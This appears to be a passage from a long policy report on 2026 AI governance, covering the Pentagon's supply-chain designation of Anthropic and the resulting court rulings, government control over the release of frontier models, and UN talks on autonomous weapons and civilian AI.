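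| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Military contractors may not deal with Anthropic at all | None, as the government conceded | August ruling found it unlawful |
| First designation, 3 March | No Anthropic products in national security systems | Section 3252 of the military code, from 2010 | August ruling set it aside |
| Second designation, 3 March | No Claude in the Pentagon's supply chain | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | September ruling upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

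Government lawyers soon described the first designation more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon and even, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. By then more than 100 of Anthropic's business customers had contacted it with worries about the ban. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures took effect.

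Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the other three measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. In their order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military purchasing during the war with Iran (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

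### The San Francisco ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She began with the wording of section 3252, which Congress passed because it feared that foreign suppliers might tamper with military computers. The section applies when "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that the section targets covert acts, so it does not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms.

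Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law required. He had to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters. The Pentagon's own rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The Pentagon could have taken the less drastic step of no longer buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The government replied that this would not have dealt with Claude inside other contractors' products. Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memo and that ordinary purchasing rules have ways of dealing with subcontractors.

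She concluded that the official reasons were a pretext. In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. After the company showed that it had no access to installed models, the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon tests every new version before installing it. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, but argued that it could no longer trust the company.

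That argument led to the constitutional part of the ruling, in which Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people or companies for protected speech. In his memo, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown, and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment, which generally requires it to tell a company the accusations against it and let it respond before imposing a penalty like this.

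Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not shown clearly enough which limit he broke. Lin also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the 2018 law has a wider definition than section 3252, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function to the user. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but found that the definition does not require a bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

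Katsas and Rao were also less persuaded by the evidence that Anthropic cannot reach an installed model. The company shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. At the hearing in May, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Hegseth's January memo gives this point some support, because if the armed forces install new models within 30 days of release, they depend more on the developer's good faith and have less time for the tests that Lin relied on.

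The majority rejected the procedural complaints. It held that Hegseth could make a "clean break" rather than investigate every use of Claude by every large contractor. It also considered any failure to give advance notice harmless, because the Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

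Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" after acts such as sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function, and Henderson interpreted the word in light of those acts, as lawyers often do with lists. On her reading, manipulation has to be subversive and deceptive, so the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

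The wording partly supports each side. Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, which suggests that it wanted the newer law to reach further. But every developer of a language model trains it to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation regardless of motive, they all present a supply-chain risk, and the law largely lets the defence secretary decide which to exclude. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's deliberations points to different threats.

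### Where the two rulings conflict

The rulings do not conflict on what the two statutes mean. The government had argued on 3 September that the two designations were separate actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The D.C. Circuit agreed and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252.

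The two rulings are much harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Both courts were judging the same few weeks and largely the same officials, and both had to decide whether the Pentagon would have blacklisted a company that refused its terms quietly. The government's best evidence is that Amodei had argued for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic only after he rejected the contract term. But Anthropic's limits had been in place for about two years, and nobody at the Pentagon recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The judges may also have had different speech in mind. The D.C. Circuit contrasted the refusal with Anthropic's support for regulation, whereas Lin focused on the company's criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations.

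Just Security describes the legal problem behind this disagreement. The Supreme Court has told judges to defer to presidents on national security and, in a 2019 case about the census, to reject reasons that officials appear to have contrived, but it has said little about what to do when a contrived reason concerns national security. On the public evidence, Lin's account of the motive seems stronger. It is hard to believe that officials feared sabotage by a company they were about to sign a contract with, and whose next model, Mythos, the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying by April. Even so, a government can have a genuine reason to drop a supplier and still punish it for speaking out. Anthropic would probably have lost its Pentagon business over the contract dispute anyway, but not its other government customers.

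On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

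Neither court had to decide whether the armed forces should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Even if Anthropic wins on every claim, the Pentagon can buy a model from a company that does not limit these uses.

### What rival companies agreed to

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns. One was xAI. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) mentions plans in January to put xAI's model, Grok, on classified and unclassified Pentagon networks.

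OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and kept people responsible for the use of force. Amodei called part of this arrangement "safety theater" in an internal message that soon leaked, but he was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his verdict should be treated with some caution. The two companies' stated aims were similar, but OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, whereas Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even where the law allowed the use. If OpenAI described its contract correctly, the Pentagon objected less to limits on surveillance and force than to a supplier making them stricter than the law.

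Many people outside Anthropic filed court briefs supporting it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, former heads of the armed services, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. Another came from the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaign on privacy. The docket lists one brief for the Pentagon, from a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute. The number of briefs is weak evidence of who is right, but it suggests that concern about the government's methods extended well beyond one company's supporters.

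### Control over the release of new models

While the lawsuits continued, the government became more involved in decisions about frontier models. In June, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Under the January memo, the Pentagon was supposed to deploy new models within 30 days after release, so a model could go from government testers to military staff in about two months.

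On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company could not restore them until 1 July, 19 days later. Export controls are mainly meant to stop technology from leaving the country, but they can also restrict sharing it with foreign nationals inside the United States. A company that cannot reliably tell which users are foreign nationals may therefore have to withdraw a product from everyone. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, whatever the June order said. Companies are unlikely to treat a "voluntary" request as optional after seeing a competitor forced to withdraw its best products.

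A White House accord followed on 29 September. Together, the order, the export controls and the accord address the risks that AI could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and that people could lose control of it. They do not cover discrimination, work, privacy or the armed forces' own weapons. A model could therefore satisfy the government on every risk it examines and still give older job applicants lower scores, or help an agency compile profiles of people who have done nothing wrong.

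The omissions do not show that security displaced these subjects, because discrimination and privacy problems mostly arise from how an employer or agency uses a model, and a check before release is a poor way to find them. But no other federal rule filled the gap in 2026, and the administration was trying to override the state laws that partly did.

### Fast powers and the rights they leave out

The best argument for using security powers is that they were the only quick ones the government had, and waiting for Congress would be reckless if a model could help someone attack a power grid. The letter telling Anthropic of its designation came eight days after Hegseth's ultimatum, while Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination had still not taken effect after two years. Developers release new models every few months, so they may have retired the models that prompted a statute before it reaches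 the courts.

Security agencies also know things that civilian regulators do not. An intelligence service that attacks foreign networks is well placed to judge whether a model would make such attacks easier, and it may be unable to publish its reasons without teaching attackers something useful. If a government keeps a dangerous model away from terrorists, it protects job applicants and employers equally well, and neither group needs to know about it or have a right to sue.

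However, the Anthropic case shows that acting quickly can lead to mistakes. Michael warned in a memo that the company could disable Claude mid-operation, a claim the government later stopped defending. Lin pointed out that Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding if officials had asked first. Acting quickly also requires staff, and thirty days of early access are of little use if the government's small testing centre has too few experts.

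The government can also act quickly without acting in secret. On 6 January 2024, the day after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded similar aircraft. It acted under a public statute and published its order and reasons. Congress could give a regulator similar powers over AI models, with a right of appeal and a closed procedure for classified evidence. The case for relying on export controls and purchasing law is strong only until Congress does so.

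The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the June framework. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether officials treat companies alike, or whether they hold back a model because it is dangerous or because its maker has annoyed them. Lin's finding of retaliation is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

Companies would also find an export order harder to challenge than a supply-chain label. Several of Anthropic's victories in San Francisco came under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export-control statute, exempts most decisions made under it from that kind of review. A company could still bring constitutional claims, but those are usually harder to win.

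Ordinary people have even fewer ways to object than Anthropic, which could go to court because it had contracts, customers and a reputation to lose. If an agency used a model to track everyone at a protest, a protester could not enforce Anthropic's contract terms because she would not be a party to them, and she would probably never find out about the tracking. The Constitution and surveillance statutes would still protect her in principle, but she would need evidence to use them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain, or nearly certain, to intercept their communications.

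Supporters of security powers are probably right about sudden and catastrophic dangers, at least until Congress creates something better. For privacy and fairness, speed matters less than rights that people can use, and none of the 2026 measures created any. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, security also conflicted directly with a civilian concern, because the government penalised the company for keeping a limit on the surveillance of Americans. The loss to civilians was smaller than it appears, because Anthropic could neither enforce that limit nor check whether the Pentagon respected it.

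A private contract was always a weak safeguard, because Amodei could have dropped its restrictions whenever the business required, much as Google dropped its pledge on weapons. The Pentagon fairly objected that an unelected executive should not settle these questions, but its alternative left them to officials who could interpret or change their own policies. Congress could settle them by banning the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans and requiring a person to approve lethal attacks. These limits would apply even under a contract allowing "any lawful use", whichever company supplied the model.

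## Talks between states on military AI, 2013–2026

A congressional ban on some military uses of AI would bind only the United States. Rules that also bound Russia or China would need an agreement between states, and diplomats have been discussing one since 2013. By late 2026 most governments taking part said they wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons or were open to them, but no such rules existed. The UN was also building separate institutions for civilian AI, whose mandates exclude military uses.

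### The forums and how they decide

Governments discuss AI in several forums, which differ in membership, subject and voting rules.

| Forum | Subject | Members | How it decides | Can it make binding rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Autonomous weapons | 128 states | Consensus | Yes, for states that ratify a protocol |
| General Assembly, First Committee | Disarmament and security, including military AI | 193 states | Majority vote | No |
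| REAIM summits | Military AI | Governments, with companies, academics and campaigners attending | Each government chooses whether to endorse the outcome | No |
| US-led political declaration | Military AI | States that endorse it | Each government chooses | No |
| US–China summits | Anything the two presidents raise | Two states | Both agree | Only if they sign a treaty |
| General Assembly, Second Committee | Development, including civilian AI | 193 states | Majority vote | No |

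Only the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has an existing procedure for turning such talks into law. It is a framework treaty with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and its members could add a sixth on autonomous weapons. But they decide by consensus, so any member can block a text. If each of the 128 member governments independently had a 99% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that none would object would be about 28%.

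A large advantage of consensus is that the strongest armed forces are more likely to accept the result. In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined the ban. When the CCW failed to ban landmines, a group of governments negotiated a much stricter treaty elsewhere in 1997, but none of those three countries has joined it. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia.

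The CCW talks are also limited to autonomous weapons, so decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven fall largely outside the one forum that could write binding rules.

### The CCW talks from 2013 to 2025

In April 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, urged states to halt work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. That November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided to take up the subject. They held informal meetings from 2014 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017.

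In 2019 the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. They affirmed that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because a machine cannot be held accountable. Under the principles, states should also review whether new weapons are legal and guard them against hacking and against theft by terrorists. The only principle on civilian AI is that the talks should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The principles set no limit on what a weapon may attack or how long it may search for a target, so governments that disagreed on most other issues could accept them.

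Many states wanted to begin treaty negotiations at the CCW's review conference in 2021 but could not get consensus. The United States preferred a voluntary code of conduct. In March 2022, weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the expert group's agenda, so the group had to meet informally.

In 2023 the members agreed on a new mandate for the experts, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This meant drafting possible contents for an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The Dutch chair produced a "rolling text" and revised it after each session. The text combined a ban on autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully with requirements for human judgement and control over the rest.

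In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for Stop Killer Robots.

### What each side wants

The main legal dispute is whether the existing law of war is enough. According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions at the 2026 review conference. American diplomats have argued for years that existing law covers these weapons, that better guidance could spare civilians, and that an early ban might prevent that.

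Russia also holds that existing law governs the technology. It cited an earlier paper in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia is fighting a drone war and has no intention of stopping, so it has an obvious reason to prefer the law as it stands, but so would any army that had invested heavily in autonomy.

China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it told the CCW that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It then defined these weapons so narrowly that hardly any would qualify: a weapon would have to act without human control throughout its mission, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn new behaviour by itself. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China can support a ban with very little effect on its own programmes. It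 later suggested separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which is closer to the rolling text.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a treaty. They and most other governments at the conference argued that the law of war was not written with automated targeting in mind. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

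The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has made the most specific proposal. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict and on those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets and on the area and time in which they operate. It argues that the law requires commanders to judge each attack, which they cannot do if they don't know what a weapon will strike or when. It also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine's sensors determine who dies.

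These positions would treat two hypothetical drones very differently. One is set to attack any tank in an empty valley over the next half-hour, and the other to search a town for armed men for 12 hours. The ICRC would probably allow the first and would ban the second. The United States and Russia would apply the same general test to both, whether the commander could comply with the law of war, and the second would have trouble passing it. China's 2018 definition would cover neither drone if an operator could call it back.

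Treaty supporters have the better argument about clarity. Existing law doesn't specify how large an area a weapon may search or for how long, so two honest commanders could reach very different answers. Their argument is weaker on enforcement. A treaty would make violations easier to condemn, but inspectors would struggle to find them, because a drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update may remove the need for approval.

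### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The expert group finished its work in early September 2026 with a non-binding text. The News International called the agreement a breakthrough in *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, wrote that Russia and the United States had heavily watered down the text.

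The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. The seven states proposed that the CCW negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported this early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline. In the drafting that followed, the proposal lost most of its content by early Saturday.

| Stage | Wording of the draft mandate |
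|---|---|
| Opening proposal | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
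| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", with the head of its delegation insisting that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text during the week. The majority made concessions to both, including dropping the word "protocol". States also argued over what the agreement would do. By Thursday the draft said that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary", which suited those who thought existing law was enough. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the last sessions were closed, so the details of who said what may be unreliable. News agencies agree on the broad outline. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer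 robots' pact* (2026) reports reluctance among countries that have the technology, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as an opponent alongside the United States and Russia. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said the military powers had imposed many obstacles.

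At the conference's mid-point, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist makes the weaker claim that the same 98 either support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its members. Under a voting rule like the General Assembly's, the seven states would very probably have got their mandate.

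The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calls this outcome a "significant achievement" but accepts that it could be seen as falling short. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026. Switzerland, which chaired the talks, defended the compromise as the most that consensus would allow. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

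The change of verb probably matters least, since a 2019 General Assembly resolution, proposed by Russia, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime led to a treaty that states finished in 2024. Losing the words "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more, because without them the experts could spend two years on a document that merely restates existing law. The new mandate is still a small advance on the 2023 one, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself rather than elements of it.

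### Votes in the General Assembly

Support for action on autonomous weapons looks much larger in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on them in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia voted against and China abstained. The United States voted for that resolution and for another in 2024, but voted against one in 2025. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported the latest resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A vote for one of these resolutions is not necessarily a vote for a treaty, since a government can support further work without committing itself to binding limits. The 163 is also not directly comparable with the 98, because the two bodies have different members.

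In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea initiated a second set of Assembly resolutions, which covers military AI more generally, including decision-support systems as well as weapons. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, described the UN's discussions as a new forum for global governance and norms on military AI. On 30 October 2026 the First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted to hold structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. These will have to start with basic questions, because states have not yet agreed on what the talks should produce.

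States that are tired of the CCW could use the Assembly to write a treaty, as they did in a similar way with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on that treaty in March 2013. A few days later its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020, but Russia never has, and the United States signed without ratifying. Major military powers would probably also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons made this way. The treaty could still influence them through their suppliers and allies, and it would give lawyers a standard to cite.

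### The REAIM summits and the American declaration

REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, began in The Hague in February 2023. It was meant to let governments discuss all military AI with companies and academics, without having to negotiate law. Its outcome documents are voluntary, yet the number of states endorsing them has fallen.

| Summit | Outcome | States endorsing at the time | United States | China |
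|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to action | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The states that endorsed the Spanish summit's document in February 2026, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. Part of the fall in endorsements may be due to the text, because governments find it easier to sign a vague call to action than a longer list of practices. Delegates also told reporters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. The two states with the most advanced AI both declined to sign even though the document had no legal force, so their only objection to common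 rules cannot be that a treaty would bind them.

The United States had earlier tried to set such standards itself. At the first REAIM summit, in February 2023, it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states agreed to review whether new systems are legal, test them, train their users, minimise unintended bias and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also agreed that senior officials would oversee the most consequential uses. The February version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version, in November 2023, left this out.

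The declaration resembles the safeguards that the Biden administration wrote for its own security agencies in 2024, and it has a similar weakness because it depends on each government's continued interest. The Trump administration rescinded the domestic safeguards. This did not cancel the declaration, but it gave allies less reason to think that the United States takes it seriously.

### The Trump–Xi understanding

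The United States and China have made more progress in direct talks than through any of these summits. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment.

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but a working channel could be important if automated systems clashed by accident.

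They met again in Shenzhen in November, where Trump, Xi and Putin also announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks (Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026)). In a television interview on 20 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He added that competition between the two countries would not affect this (Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

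Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The two governments' accounts of the September summit differed, which is a reason not to rely on one government's version. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had discussed AI in depth, but not that they had agreed on the term. It said only that it respected the American wording and that the two sides could talk further and seek consensus (赵 (2026), in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*).

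Even if Xi agreed to exactly what Bessent described, the wording is ambiguous. Bessent spoke of "any" military decision in one phrase and of "major" actions in the next. If only major actions count, a drone that picks out and destroys a single truck by itself would be permitted, and so might a thousand such drones, as long as their combined strikes were not classed as a major operation. "Involved" could describe both an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name and a general who orders an offensive and leaves every later choice of target to software. Bessent also said that no major operation should be "launched" without a person, which leaves unclear whether a person must stay involved afterwards. The wording could also be read to include or exclude cyberattacks and automatic missile defence.

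The understanding still has some value because it extends the idea of human control from nuclear weapons to other uses of force and gives each government words to quote if the other appears to break them. It would also have been a natural basis for compromise in Geneva, where the CCW conference was entering its last night as Bessent spoke, but American diplomats there continued to resist a binding text. Their resistance is consistent with the understanding, since Washington accepts human involvement as a policy and objects to making it law. Still, it suggests that the understanding has not changed much yet.

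### Companies in the room

Companies have much of the expertise on military AI, and diplomats want access to it. REAIM has included industry since the start, and the states that endorsed the 2026 document called for closer links with industry. In 2024 the General Assembly asked for companies' views as well as governments'. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) launched its own forum on military AI in October 2026. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), the institute is also consulting defence companies, software developers and investors on "practical, voluntary guidelines" for the industry. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, argues that companies' design decisions determine whether a system is reliable and can operate within the law.

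In *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warn that industry's involvement in military AI policy can turn into undue influence over the rules. They accept that governments need companies' help. States have insisted that decisions should remain theirs alone, but Blanchard and Bruun reply that formal control does not guarantee independent judgement. Officials need to know enough to set the terms of industry's involvement and to recognise when advice is serving a company's interests.

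A supplier might tell diplomats that logging every target its software proposes is technically impossible. If that is true, a rule requiring logs would be useless, but if the supplier only wants to save money or avoid lawsuits, the rule could be the best protection civilians get. A foreign ministry without engineers can't tell which is the case, and most ministries have very few. The danger is greater while governments haven't agreed on their aims, because whoever arrives with a finished proposal is likely to shape the discussion.

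Companies do not always want weaker rules, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Governments, not companies, were the main obstacle in Geneva. Industry capture is a more serious risk in the voluntary forums, where companies help write standards that nobody enforces. A company could meet such a standard and then cite it to argue against binding law. States could reduce the risk by publishing who contributed which passages and paying independent engineers to check technical claims.

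### The UN's civilian track

The UN handles non-military uses of AI separately. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a yearly global dialogue in which governments and others discuss how to govern it. The resolution excludes military uses from both. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, over objections from the United States.

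States are also divided on civilian AI. On 25 November 2026, four days after the CCW conference ended, the Second Committee, which deals with economic development, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development. It also addresses support for the panel and the dialogue.

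Russia introduced the text. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful part in creating AI and setting its rules. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussion had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. Mexico voted in favour but wanted states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

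These votes do not show which governments want AI rules and which don't. Russia, which would not accept the word "negotiate" for weapons, sponsored the Second Committee's text on civilian AI. Ireland and New Zealand, which had led the push for a weapons treaty, opposed it. Of the main participants, the United States was unusual in resisting both. These positions partly reflect the content of the civilian text, which concerned which UN body should discuss AI and would not have given anyone a right against a biased algorithm. The 57 votes against it are therefore weak evidence that those governments opposed protections in civilian uses of AI.

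### Systems that fall between the tracks

A strong practical argument for discussing military and civilian AI separately is that deadlock over military AI is then less likely to hold up civilian work. The UN now has a standing panel and a yearly dialogue on civilian AI, which it would probably not have if states had insisted on settling weapons at the same time. If the panel had to report on targeting software, governments would fight over its members and withhold data, and its work on jobs or discrimination might never appear. Thirteen years of argument over autonomous weapons did not stop the UN from taking up civilian questions, which is evidence that the military debate has not crowded them out, at least in terms of attention and institutions.

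The separation works less well for dual-use systems. In March 2022 Ukraine began using software from Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of facial photographs from the internet, to identify dead soldiers and vet people at checkpoints. The same month, Italy's privacy regulator announced a €20 million fine against the company for collecting such images unlawfully. The UN's scientific panel could study how the software affects privacy in Italian cities, but not how often it misidentifies people at Ukrainian checkpoints, although such an error may get someone killed. The CCW talks would not cover this use either, because face-recognition software is not a weapon.

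Language models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose the panel found that a widely used model became much less accurate when its users were in a hurry. Hospitals and armies would both need to know, but only the hospitals' use would fall within the panel's mandate. States could discuss the military use in the First Committee's dialogues, but these have no scientific body, and their participants may well be the last to learn of the finding.

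The UN's panel and dialogue on AI exclude military uses but not national security, so they cover domestic surveillance by police and civilian intelligence agencies. On paper this is broader than the EU's AI Act, which exempts national security altogether. But the panel can only publish findings and the dialogue can only discuss them, so neither can make a security service answer questions, and their coverage does little for a person on a secret watchlist.

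Two tracks can also strain the diplomats who have to follow both. In 2027 a small country's mission in Geneva will have to cover the CCW experts and the new dialogues on military AI, while its colleagues in New York prepare for the second global dialogue on civilian AI. Zambia abstained on 25 November because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part meaningfully in that dialogue. Rich states can send separate teams to all these talks, but where a poorer state has only one person available, security talks may well take up the time that person would have spent on civilian ones.

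Merging the tracks would probably give the military powers more opportunities to obstruct the civilian one. It would be easier to keep the mandates separate but share findings between the tracks, which would not require any state to accept a new rule. The panel could report on the general reliability of models and on how people come to trust them too much, without mentioning any army, and the First Committee could put those reports on the agenda of its Geneva dialogues.

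## Whether there is an AI arms race at the end of 2026

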